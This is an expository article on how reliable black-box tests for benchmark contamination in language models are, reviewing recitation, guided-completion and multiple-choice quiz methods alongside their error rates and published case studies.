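# How Reliable Are Black-Box Tests for Benchmark Contamination in Language Models?

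## What a contamination detector can see and what it must assume

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, and developers report benchmark scores as evidence of what a language model can do. Language models learn from very large collections of text, much of it scraped from the web, where many benchmarks are also published. When test items end up in a model's training text, the benchmark is contaminated for that model, so a good score may reflect memory of the items rather than the skill they were meant to measure. The companies behind the leading models seldom publish their training data, so outside researchers have devised tests that use only a model's answers.

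SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, illustrates the difficulty. Each task comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to write the fix. In one task, the login code of Django, a web framework, queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. The report and its fix have been public since at least 2023, when the original SWE-bench came out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes giving GPT-5.2 the task's ID and a small part of its description, then asking for the code change. The model named the right file and method and produced the line that the real fix had added, `if username is None or password is None`.

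The Django reply does not show whether the model remembered the solution. Half of the condition in its code is in the hint, and a competent programmer would guess the rest of the approach. The password check is not in the hint, but a careful programmer might well add it. The model said its code came from memory, but that is no evidence either way, because the prompt had announced a memory game. OpenAI had stronger evidence from two other models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a changed validation pattern from an ID alone. OpenAI concluded that all three models had trained on at least some of the tasks. An outsider with only the Django reply would need several assumptions to reach that conclusion.

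### When an item counts as seen

Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, a review of detectors' assumptions, give a definition that is easy to work with. Let D_M be all the text that model M trained on, and let b(x, x′) be a rule that returns 1 when two texts count as the same and 0 when they do not. Then, for a test item x:

f(M, x) = 1 if some x′ in D_M has b(x, x′) = 1, and f(M, x) = 0 otherwise.

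A dataset is fully contaminated if f is 1 for every item, partially contaminated if f is 1 for at least one, and clean if f is 0 for every item. A 500-item benchmark therefore counts as partially contaminated whether one item leaked or 499 did. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) instead uses α, the fraction of items that the model trained on, which is more useful.

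Most of the difficulty lies in b, which Fu and colleagues leave the researcher to choose. Developers, who can search their own training data, have made different choices. According to Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and of 50 characters for GPT-4. For PaLM, Google flagged an item when at least 70% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the training data. For Llama 2, Meta looked for matching runs of more than ten tokens (the words or word fragments that a model reads and writes) and allowed up to four mismatches.

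All of these rules compare strings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) compared content instead. They counted a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. For example, one item in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. In the published training data of the open model Olmo 3, they found a function that does the same job by a different method, with different variable names. A rule that looks for long shared strings gives f = 0 for that item, while theirs gives f = 1. By their rule, every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate in the data they searched. GPT-4's 50-character rule would have caught 0.27% of the duplicate pairs.

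A solution to another Django task in SWE-bench Verified can pass the tests only if it uses a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly require. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1, a detail from the project's release notes. No string-matching rule would count those release notes as the test item, even though they contained the information the model needed.

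Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025) note in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* that the field has no unified definition of contamination, and that some researchers count overlap as contamination only if it improves performance. That definition leaves no word for overlap that doesn't improve performance. It is clearer to use "contamination" for the presence of test items in the training data, verbatim or altered, and to name the effects separately.

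### Exposure, memorization, scores and ability

A model has been exposed to a text if it trained on it, and has memorized the text if it can reproduce or recognize its particular wording. Controlled experiments have found exposure without memorization, memorization without a higher score, and a higher score without ability that carries over to new problems. People arguing about contamination can easily make the mistake of inferring each of these from the one before.

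A model can train on a text and not have it memorized by the end of training. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in some added texts, including benchmark questions, each inserted a known number of times. When they inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the model had forgotten them by the end.

Memorizing test items does not always raise a model's score on them. The Hubble team inserted items from WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reading, into the training data in multiple-choice form, then tested the model in fill-in-the-blank form. Accuracy fell as the number of inserted copies rose, and the model did worse on these items than on items it had not been trained on. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) put between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set,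 5,000 competition problems with solutions, into the training data of small models. With one copy, almost all the models predicted the solutions' wording better than the team estimated they could have after any amount of training on clean data, but the share of problems solved stayed near the baseline up to about ten copies.

The scores jumped at around 100 copies. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the scores fell back to those of uncontaminated models, which were almost zero. So contamination can raise a score without giving the model any ability that generalizes. But the largest of these models had 344 million parameters and could not do competition mathematics anyway, so we can learn little from the experiment about how memorization and skill combine in a model that has both.

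The effect of exposure on a score also varies. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used 2,048 programming tasks whose correct answers depended on an arbitrary fact missing from the task, so skill could not help. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared the two versions on the same tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from a chance level of 25%. On database tasks, the gain for Gemma 4 31B was more than three times that for Mistral 7B. Knowing that f = 1 is therefore not enough to determine how many points to subtract.

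It also does not show where a particular answer came from. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, distinguish whether the model memorized a correct answer from what it would have answered otherwise. On an easy item, the model would often have been right anyway. A detector tests for exposure, or at best memorization, but most people who use one want to know about the score.

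### What an outsider can observe

Full access includes both the training data and the model's weights, so one can pick a rule b and search the data instead of inferring exposure. Gray-box access gives the probability that the model assigns to each token, but not the weights or the data. Black-box access gives only the text of the model's replies.

Moving from gray-box to black-box access loses a great deal of information. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, but a black-box tester sees only the token it prints. Suppose one model gives the right next word a probability of 0.95 because it trained on the passage, and another gives it 0.6 from general knowledge of English. If both print their likeliest word, the outputs are identical. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in *Uncovering the Tells*. Placing related text before a passage changed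 the model's top choice at only about one position in ten, and any shift in the probabilities at the other positions was hidden. Sampling the same position repeatedly gives a rough estimate of the probability, but it takes many queries.

Developers of leading models rarely give outsiders more than this. Fu and colleagues checked the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that none had disclosed its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the topics companies were most opaque about. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4.

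The interfaces to frontier models also expose few or no token probabilities, according to Lau and colleagues. Some providers have withdrawn assistant prefill for newer models. Prefill lets the user write the start of a reply that the model then continues, and OpenAI used it to probe Claude and Gemini.

### The four premises

An auditor with black-box access has to reason from a reply back to a training set. The argument needs four premises.

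1. Exposure leaves a trace in the model.
2. The trace shows in the output under the prompt used.
3. Nothing else produces the same output.
4. The chosen threshold separates seen from unseen data for this model and dataset.

If all four premises hold, the detector's result matches f. Premises 1 and 2 justify concluding "clean" from "no sign of the item". If either fails, the detector passes contaminated data as clean, which is a false negative. Premise 3 justifies concluding "contaminated" from "signs of the item". If it fails, the detector flags clean data as contaminated, which is a false positive. A failure of premise 4 can cause either error.

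The Hubble models that forgot their early texts violate premise 1. Those texts are contamination by definition, but they left no trace for a test to find. Shihab and colleagues state the limiting case formally. If outputs on seen items follow the same distribution as outputs on clean items, the false positive and false negative rates of any possible test add up to 1. A test that wrongly flags 5% of clean benchmarks will then catch only 5% of contaminated ones, which is no better than flagging benchmarks at random.

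Premise 2 fails when the trace exists but the prompt does not bring it out. Wei and colleagues could see memorization in an 8-billion-parameter Hubble model's probabilities for Wikipedia passages inserted four times into the training data. When they tested whether the model reproduced the passage, they found a difference only at 16 or more copies. A model's refusal to answer can also hide a trace.

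The Django fix shows how premise 3 can fail, since a model could have worked out much of the line from the hint. The questioner could also leak the answer. OpenAI automated its probing by having a second model, GPT-5, question the target over 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the true fix, so OpenAI used a judge model to check that it had not given too much away. Predictable text causes the same problem on a larger scale, because a model may continue a stock phrase correctly without having seen the document. Lau and colleagues accept that black-box evidence alone cannot prove that a developer trained on specific data.

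Premise 4 is needed because most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off that turns the score into a verdict. A cut-off that worked on one model may flag everything on another.

### Error rates, AUC and base rates

The true positive rate is the share of contaminated cases that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) illustrate both rates in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, using three gray-box detectors with fixed cut-offs. They paired four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models whose training corpus is public, with four parts of that corpus. This gave 16 cases of text that the models had trained on and 16 of held-out text.

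| Detector | Trained-on cases flagged | Held-out cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference (compares the suspect data with data known to be unseen) | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference (generates its own comparison data) | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| CoDeC (checks whether examples from the same dataset lower the model's confidence) | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

CoDeC flags everything here, so it has a perfect true positive rate but cannot tell the two kinds of text apart. Across the whole study of 25 models, 201 of 335 outcomes were correct.

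AUC, which does not depend on the choice of cut-off, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen seen text a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. If two seen texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two unseen texts score 0.5 and 0.2, the seen text scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

A single AUC figure can hide large differences in performance. For questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, a simple probability-based detector on the largest Hubble model had an AUC of 0.53 when the training data held one copy of each question, 0.86 at 16 copies and 1.0 at 64. AUC also averages over all cut-offs, including ones that no auditor would use. Lau and colleagues report similar AUCs for CoDeC (0.961) and their own black-box method (0.952), but with cut-offs that wrongly flag 5% of clean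 datasets, CoDeC caught 70% of the contaminated ones and their method caught 89%.

A detector that only weakly separates seen items from clean ones can still detect contamination across a whole benchmark, but this depends heavily on α, the fraction of items that leaked. Shihab and colleagues define a detector's efficacy e as the gap between its average scores on seen and clean items, divided by the standard deviation of the clean scores. To have an 80% chance of detection at a 5% false positive rate, an audit needs roughly (2.49 / αe)² items. With e = 0.5, a fully exposed benchmark needs about 25 items. If only a tenth of the items leaked, the number is nearly 2,500, five times the size of SWE-bench Verified. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. In the team's own trials, the small sample sizes given by the formula missed the target in all nine set-ups that had passed the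 validity checks.

Even when a detector's error rates are known, the chance that a flag is correct depends on how common contamination is. If 20 of 100 datasets are contaminated, a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% will, on average, flag 16 of the contaminated datasets and 8 of the 80 clean ones, so one flag in three is false. If only 10 are contaminated, the same detector will average 8 correct flags and 9 false ones.

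For a closed model, nobody outside the company knows that share. The two error rates have to come from a control set, which is data whose exposure status the auditor knows. The researchers above measured their rates on open models, so applying those rates to GPT-5.2 relies on premise 4 again.

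## Asking the model to reproduce a test item

The oldest black-box rule is that if a model can write out a test item, it trained on that item. Some researchers have applied it by asking the model for the items outright, and others by showing it the start of an item and asking for the rest.

### Asking for the first items in a dataset

In *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?* (2023), Sainz, Campos and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the first instances of a dataset, specifying the dataset's name, the split (its training, validation or test part) and a file format. They began with CoNLL-03, a 2003 dataset for finding the names of people, places and organizations in news text. Its training split opens with the headline "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb", followed by a byline and a dateline. ChatGPT reproduced all of this with the correct labels. It also produced items from the validation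 and test splits, including an annotation error that marks China as a person. The error is the most convincing evidence of memorization, because a model working out the labels itself would have had little reason to make it.

Sainz and colleagues sorted their results into three classes. A model was "contaminated" with a split if it produced real items with their labels, "suspicious" if it produced only characteristic features such as the format or the ID numbers, and "clean" if it produced neither. For ACE05, another dataset of annotated text, ChatGPT returned a made-up example in a valid format with plausible document IDs. They took even this as a sign that the model had seen the dataset. That conclusion is too strong, because papers and documentation describe a dataset's format, often with a sample record, so a model could learn the format without training on any test item.

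Reciting a dataset's first items doesn't show that the model was trained on the rest, because the opening is the part most likely to appear in a tutorial or a web preview. When Sainz and colleagues searched ROOTS, the training corpus of the open model BLOOM, they found the first sentence of CoNLL-03 with its annotations and nothing else from the dataset.

A failure to recite an item proves even less, because the prompt gives the model so few cues. A model may be able to continue an item from the middle but not reproduce it when prompted with its position in a file.

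### Completing a partial item

In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) gave the model more help. They drew ten random items from a split, cut each one short, and asked the model to finish it, using two prompts. In the "guided" prompt, they named the dataset and the split and asked for the exact original wording. In the "general" prompt, they named neither and asked only for a suitable continuation. They included the item's label, if it had one, in both prompts.

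The main example comes from WNLI, a set of sentence pairs that tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The first sentence of the pair describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree, followed by "It waited at the top." The second sentence is labeled as following from the first. Under the guided prompt, GPT-4 wrote "The cat waited at the top", which matches the second sentence in the dataset exactly. It wrote a longer sentence about the cat being at the top of the tree after the chase when given the general prompt.

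The paper has two ways of judging the whole split from such completions. Algorithm 1 measures how much each completion overlaps with the true ending, using ROUGE-L and BLEURT. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order, while BLEURT is a trained model that scores similarity of meaning. In the WNLI example, the true ending has six words, the general completion has 15, and they share five in order. The general completion's ROUGE-L score, computed in the usual way, is therefore 2 × 5 / (6 + 15), or about 0.48, compared with 1 for the guided completion.

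Algorithm 1 averages each prompt's scores over the ten items and tests whether the guided prompt's average is higher by more than chance would explain. It uses a bootstrap, which redraws ten items from the original ten with replacement, recomputes the difference between the two averages, and repeats this 10,000 times. Roughly, if the guided prompt scores higher in at least 95% of the redraws, the algorithm labels the split contaminated.

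Such a gap could arise without contamination. Golchin and Surdeanu argue that it could not, since the two prompts differ only in the dataset and split names, but only the guided prompt includes an instruction to reproduce the original wording. The name "WNLI" could also help the model, because the second sentence in a WNLI item is usually a short restatement with a noun in place of the pronoun. A model that had learned this from a description of the dataset would score higher under the guided prompt without having seen a single item.

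The WNLI example may be a case of this. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same sentence with the wrong label, it wrote "The dog waited at the top." They present this as evidence that including the label helps prevent false positives. But the model chose the noun that fits the label, and someone who knew how WNLI works could have done the same without having seen the item. ROUGE-L would score the dog sentence 0.83 against the original, although the two have opposite meanings.

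Algorithm 2 drops the general prompt and uses GPT-4, given four graded examples, to judge whether each completion is an exact match, a near-exact match or neither. It labels the split contaminated if the ten items produce at least one exact match or at least two near-exact matches.

A near-exact match is weaker evidence of contamination when the prompt already contains most of the matching words. For one item in RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, the prompt included the news that Nicolas Cage's new son and Superman are both named Kal-el. GPT-4 continued with "Nicolas Cage's new son is named Kal-el", and the original has "Nicolas Cage's son is called Kal-el". This counted as near-exact, but nearly every word was in the prompt. A match on a problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, is much stronger evidence. The prompt ended partway through a question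 about how long John would take to write 3, and GPT-4 added "books of 400 pages each?" The original has "books that are 400 pages each?", and the number 400 does not appear in the prompt.

### What the agreement figures measured

The researchers tried both algorithms on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, using two splits of each of seven datasets, and ran the method of Sainz and colleagues for comparison. GPT-4 gave a "suspicious" result every time, probably because of a filter against reproducing copyrighted text. The table shows how often each method agreed with human judges.

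| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for first items, "suspicious" counted as wrong | 0 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Asking for first items, "suspicious" read in the most favourable way | 9 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Algorithm 1 with BLEURT | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Algorithm 1 with ROUGE-L | 13 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Algorithm 2 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

These figures measure agreement with two human experts, though they are often read as accuracy at detecting contamination, and the paper's abstract presents them that way too. The experts did not know what OpenAI had trained on. They read the model's completions and applied the same rule as Algorithm 2, which requires one exact match or two near-exact ones. The 14 out of 14 therefore shows that GPT-4 grades copies much as people do, but it can't show whether the rule is right, because the experts used the same rule.

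The GPT-3.5 results are weaker still. The human judges flagged only one of the 14 splits, the test split of XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries. Algorithm 2 flagged none, so it agreed with the judges on 13 splits but missed the only one they considered contaminated. ROUGE-L agreed with them on 7 of 14, no better than chance. It flagged six splits that the judges had passed and missed the one they had flagged. Two of the six were the WNLI splits, where naming the dataset raised the overlap scores significantly even though the judges found too few copies to meet their rule. This would be expected if the model inferred the format from the name.

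The paper includes one test in which the contamination was known. Golchin and Surdeanu used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 on 100 items from the training split of AG News, a collection of news articles. They trained separate copies on RTE and XSum in the same way. The judges had found all three splits clean before this training, but after it each model produced at least one exact copy. For a summary about a star devouring a planet, the original GPT-3.5 wrote a generic ending about planetary destruction, while the retrained model gave the actual ending, about Earth's fate. The researchers concluded that even one exact match is a "robust and undeniable" sign of contamination.

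The experiment shows that models can recite items they were trained on under favourable conditions. The models had trained on the items last, and each training text included the same dataset and split names as the guided prompt. The experiment doesn't show how many exposed items a model will reproduce, and an auditor needs that number to interpret a model's failure to reproduce an item.

### How many known items models reproduce

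Golchin and Surdeanu later measured how often models reproduce items they were trained on. In *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023), they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 for three passes over 1,000 items from each of two datasets, MeetingBank and AuTexTification. Both datasets appeared in 2023, too late for either model to have seen them before. The researchers then gave each model the beginnings of 100 of those items and counted exact and near-exact completions together.

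GPT-3.5 reproduced one of the 100 items sampled from each dataset. Llama 2 reproduced one from MeetingBank and none from AuTexTification. Both models had trained on every sampled item, so a perfect detector would have flagged them all.

The training had still left a trace. The same models did far better on the paper's new quiz, in which they had to recognize the original wording among altered copies. So premise 1 held, and premise 2 failed. The low figures come from a paper that uses recitation as the baseline for its own new method, but the baseline was also the researchers' own, and they had chosen how much of each item to show so as to get the most recitation. They now say the method works only for a yes-or-no verdict, and only when memorization is high.

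Neither paper establishes why the earlier fine-tuning test worked so much better. Possible reasons are that it used fewer items and different datasets, and that longer texts are harder to copy exactly.

A ten-item sample will usually miss contamination if the reproduction rate is 1%. If each item has a 1% chance of yielding a copy, the chance that none of the ten does is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. An auditor who applies the one-exact-match rule would therefore catch the contamination only 9.6% of the time. Even 9.6% is an overestimate, because the measured 1% includes near-exact copies, and the chance of getting two of those is under half a percent. The table repeats the calculation for other rates from the same paper.

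| Model and data | Items reproduced | Chance of at least one copy among ten items |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, AuTexTification, trained on every item | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, MeetingBank, trained on every item | 1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K training split | 2% | 18% |
| GPT-4, XSum test split | 7% | 52% |
| GPT-4, WNLI validation split | 15.5% | 81% |

The GSM8K row matters most after the two controlled rows, because OpenAI had disclosed that nearly all of that split was in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI's own search had found about 25% overlap between the training data and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, but GPT-4 reproduced none of the 164.

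An auditor can test more items. At a 1% rate, 161 items give an 80% chance of seeing at least one copy. But a larger sample also makes a lucky match more likely. If a model completes one clean item in 200 by luck, the one-match rule will wrongly flag a clean dataset of 161 items more than half the time. The threshold therefore has to change with the sample size (premise 4).

### Why exact recall usually takes repetition

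To copy an ending of 50 tokens, a model has to print the right token 50 times in a row. Suppose the right token is the model's first choice at 95% of positions after training, and mistakes are independent. The model will then complete only 0.95⁵⁰ of such endings, or about 8%. At 99% it will complete 61%. Real mistakes aren't independent, so these numbers are rough, but they show why a model can remember a lot about a text and still fail to recite it. One pass over a text raises the probabilities of its tokens a little, but at many positions the model's first choice will still be a more common token. Further passes make the right token the first choice at more of these positions.

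The evidence is consistent with this. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) calls repetition one of the clearest predictors of memorization. It cites earlier findings that models copy less when developers remove duplicates from the training data, and that the number of copies of a text predicts whether a model will regenerate it. *FictionalQA* (2025) tested models on invented documents, which no model could have seen before, by asking for the last 50 tokens of each. Exact completions were close to zero before training and rose with the number of passes through the documents. They stayed close to zero for invented documents held out of training. These results support the rule, at least for long endings that nobody could guess.

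Wei and colleagues found that in the Hubble models, a single copy of a test item in the training data could raise accuracy on three benchmarks, whereas verbatim recall of Wikipedia passages appeared only after 16 copies. The comparison is loose because the texts differ, but it suggests that contamination can inflate a score with far fewer copies than verbatim recall requires.

Memorization grew more slowly with the number of copies when Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into a corpus of 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so a benchmark that appeared there once or twice would be heavily diluted, although larger models also memorize from fewer copies. Texts inserted only in the last quarter of training were easier to extract than texts spread over the whole run. Experiments that fine-tune a finished model on test items add them at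 the very end of training, so they probably overestimate how well recitation detects items from early in pre-training.

Developers can also suppress recitation on purpose. *Apertus* (2025) trained two open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using Goldfish loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the training signal so that the model doesn't learn a passage as one unbroken string. Passages from Project Gutenberg books were deliberately inserted into the training data up to 128 times. Neither model reproduced them any better than passages it had never seen, even with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens, so a recitation test would miss that the models had trained on them.

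A model can also reproduce boilerplate without having trained on that exact text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) collected 1,000 sequences that a small open model, OLMo-2-1B, could complete word for word, deleted every verbatim occurrence from the training data, and trained a new model. The new model still completed a significant share of the sequences. Many of the texts that the original model had memorized were software licences, which exist in numerous slightly different versions. A match can therefore come from near-copies, or from text so standard that its wording is predictable.

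### Two recent cases with a comparison

Recitation is much more informative when the auditor also tries it on data the model can't have seen. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* for Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5's mathematics scores even with random rewards, which should teach a model nothing about mathematics. Wu and colleagues suspected that the models had already memorized the problems.

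They cut the problems short and let the models continue the text without any special instructions. In one case, they gave Qwen2.5-7B only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model supplied the rest of the question, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and then the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, made up a different question. The table shows how often two models completed the missing text exactly. MATH-500 is a public set of 500 competition problems, AIME is an annual American contest, and the version of LiveMathBench dates from May 2025, after both models were released.

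| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Qwen's results are hard to explain without contamination. A model specialized in mathematics may be better at guessing how a problem ends, but if that alone explained the results, Qwen should also have done well on the new problems. It completed none of them with 60% of the text shown. The two AIME years make the best comparison because the contest hardly changes from one year to the next, though each has only 30 problems.

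The last two columns show why the comparison was necessary, since a model given 80% of a problem can sometimes finish it even when the problem is new. At LiveMathBench's exact-match rate of 5%, a sample of ten clean items would contain at least one exact match 40% of the time, and the rule from *Time Travel in LLMs* would then give a false positive.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement learning on freshly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards helped Qwen and random ones brought no reliable gain, which fits the memory explanation. But long arithmetic expressions are a different kind of task from competition problems, so this is weaker evidence than the completions. The completion signal is also fragile, as their results for the newer Qwen3 show. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the 14-billion-parameter base model completed 43.6% of the problems exactly, while the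 post-trained version completed 7.4%.

In the second case, OpenAI investigated SWE-bench Verified and, as a result, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The company used GPT-5 to question the models about every task and a judge model to grade the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". Staff then reviewed the strong examples by hand.

Some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others. The comment and code that Claude Opus 4.5 quoted are lines that the fix deleted from Astropy, an astronomy library. They had been in Astropy's public source code, so quoting them proves exposure to the library but not necessarily to the fix. Gemini 3 Flash's reply is better evidence because, besides the validation pattern, it contained a close version of the task description and the exact line numbers of the change. Programming skill can't explain how a model produces those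 details from an ID number.

With 15 turns per task and hundreds of tasks, a questioner might get a few impressive matches by luck. OpenAI checked for this by running the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that also draws on real code repositories. It found contamination there too, but in rarer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. The comparison supports OpenAI's conclusion, but it is weaker than the one for Qwen because nobody outside the developers knows which SWE-bench Pro tasks the models had seen, and OpenAI published no counts for either benchmark. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

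## Asking the model to pick out the original wording

A second family of black-box tests assumes that language models, like people, can often recognize a sentence they couldn't recite. If so, a model that trained on a test item should be able to pick the original wording out of a set of close paraphrases.

Recognizing an ending should take less memory than reciting it. To recite it, the model's first choice must be right at every position, but to recognize it, the model only has to give the original a higher probability than the altered copies. As a rough calculation, suppose training raised the probability of each original word by 20%, which may be too little to change the model's first choice anywhere. If a paraphrase replaces eight of those words, the original's probability still rises by a factor of 1.2⁸, or about 4.3, relative to the paraphrase's. A chat model answering a multiple-choice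 question doesn't explicitly compare these probabilities, so only an experiment can show how much this advantage affects its answer.

### How the Data Contamination Quiz works

The quiz that Golchin and Surdeanu compared with their own recitation method usually covers 100 items from one split of a dataset. For each item, GPT-4 writes perturbed versions by replacing some words with synonyms but keeping the meaning, the sentence structure and any label. For example, an XSum item about the hotel chain Premier Inn "investing £35m in opening three new hotels and revamping two others" was changed to "spending £35m to open three new hotels and renovate two others".

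Each question has five options: the original, three perturbed versions, and option E, "none of the provided options". The prompt names the dataset and split, and the model must answer with only the letter of the option that matches the dataset exactly, so a copyright filter has no dataset text to block.

A model that hasn't memorized the item should choose E. But models often favor certain positions whatever the options contain, a tendency called position bias. When the researchers gave Llama 2 questions about MeetingBank with no original among the options, it chose A 67 times in 100 and C 31 times. It never chose E, which was always the correct answer. The prompt may partly explain this, because it hints that exactly one option has the original wording. If the originals had all been in position A, a model guessing this way would have picked about two-thirds of them and appeared contaminated.

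Golchin and Surdeanu therefore begin with a quiz that offers four perturbed versions and option E, but no originals. Any position from A to D that the model chooses less than a fifth of the time counts as "non-preferred". They then repeat the quiz with the originals in each non-preferred position in turn, and use the highest score as their upper estimate of contamination. The table shows GPT-4's answers for 100 items from the AG News training split.

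| Quiz | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No originals | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71 |
| New perturbed versions in position B | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Originals in position B | 6 | 88 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

GPT-4 never chose B until the originals were placed there, and then it chose B 88 times. It found 80 originals when they were in C and 75 when they were in D, so the upper estimate is 88%. The middle row shows that GPT-4 wouldn't have chosen just any new text placed in B. It doesn't rule out a preference for the originals' style, because the new text had been through the same synonym swaps as the other options.

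The lower estimate corrects for lucky guesses. Let p_o be the model's best score with the originals present, and p_e the share of questions on which it chose the same position when they were absent. Suppose the model recognizes a share κ of the originals and otherwise picks that position as often as before. Its score is then p_o = κ + (1 − κ)p_e, and solving for κ gives

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

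This is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. For AG News, p_e is 0, so κ is 0.88 and the two estimates are the same. The correction lowers the estimate for GPT-3.5 on IMDB, a set of film reviews. The model chose position C 16 times without the originals and 55 times with them, so κ = 0.39 / 0.84, or about 0.46, and the reported range is 46% to 55%.

The reported range is not a margin of error. A score of 88% on 100 randomly chosen items has a sampling error of about six percentage points either way, but the reported range for AG News has zero width.

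Taking the best of several scores also raises the estimate. If a model's true rate were 50% in each of three positions, and the quizzes were independent, the best score would average about 54%. The quizzes reuse the same items, so the real inflation is probably smaller. But it varies between models, because a model with more non-preferred positions takes more quizzes. GPT-4 had four such positions on WNLI, while Llama 2 had two on AuTexTification. Kappa doesn't correct for this, because it uses only the highest-scoring position.

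### Results when the contamination is known

Golchin and Surdeanu trained models on 1,000 items from each dataset, then built 100-item quizzes for them in which all, half or none of the items came from those 1,000. The table gives the quiz's upper estimates. The last column shows how many clean items the models picked out in the half-contaminated quiz, derived from the paper's recall figures (recall is the share of trained-on items that the model found).

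| Model and dataset | All items trained on | Half trained on | None trained on | Clean items flagged in the half-and-half quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MeetingBank | 87% | 49% | 3% | 5 of 50 |
| GPT-3.5, AuTexTification | 70% | 48% | 5% | 13 of 50 |
| Llama 2, MeetingBank | 85% | 48% | 2% | 6 of 50 |
| Llama 2, AuTexTification | 74% | 47% | 2% | 10 of 50 |

These results are good evidence that a model can recognize wording it can't recite. They also show that the "maximum" is not an upper limit, since it was 13 to 30 points too low when every item was contaminated.

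The estimates for the half-contaminated quizzes are almost perfect because two kinds of error cancel out. On AuTexTification, GPT-3.5 missed 15 of the 50 items it had trained on and flagged 13 of the 50 it hadn't, so it flagged 48 in total, close to the true count of 50. Across the four half-contaminated quizzes, the models flagged 34 of 200 clean items, or 17%. In the quizzes with no contaminated items, they flagged 12 of 400, or 3%. The gap is too large to be chance, and the paper doesn't discuss it. A model retrained on 1,000 items might learn the general style of a dataset and pick any original wording from it. That would explain the gap only if the models given the uncontaminated quizzes had not been retrained, and the paper's description suggests they had been.

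Llama 2 scored between 11% and 23% on five of seven public datasets, 40% on RTE and 1% on SAMSum, a set of chat summaries. Golchin and Surdeanu report significant contamination in every dataset they studied, but if a model can pick out the original wording of 10% to 26% of clean items, most of Llama 2's scores could be false positives. GPT-4 scored between 51% and 95% on the same datasets, which is far too high to be explained this way unless GPT-4 picks out clean originals much more easily than the two models in the controlled test did.

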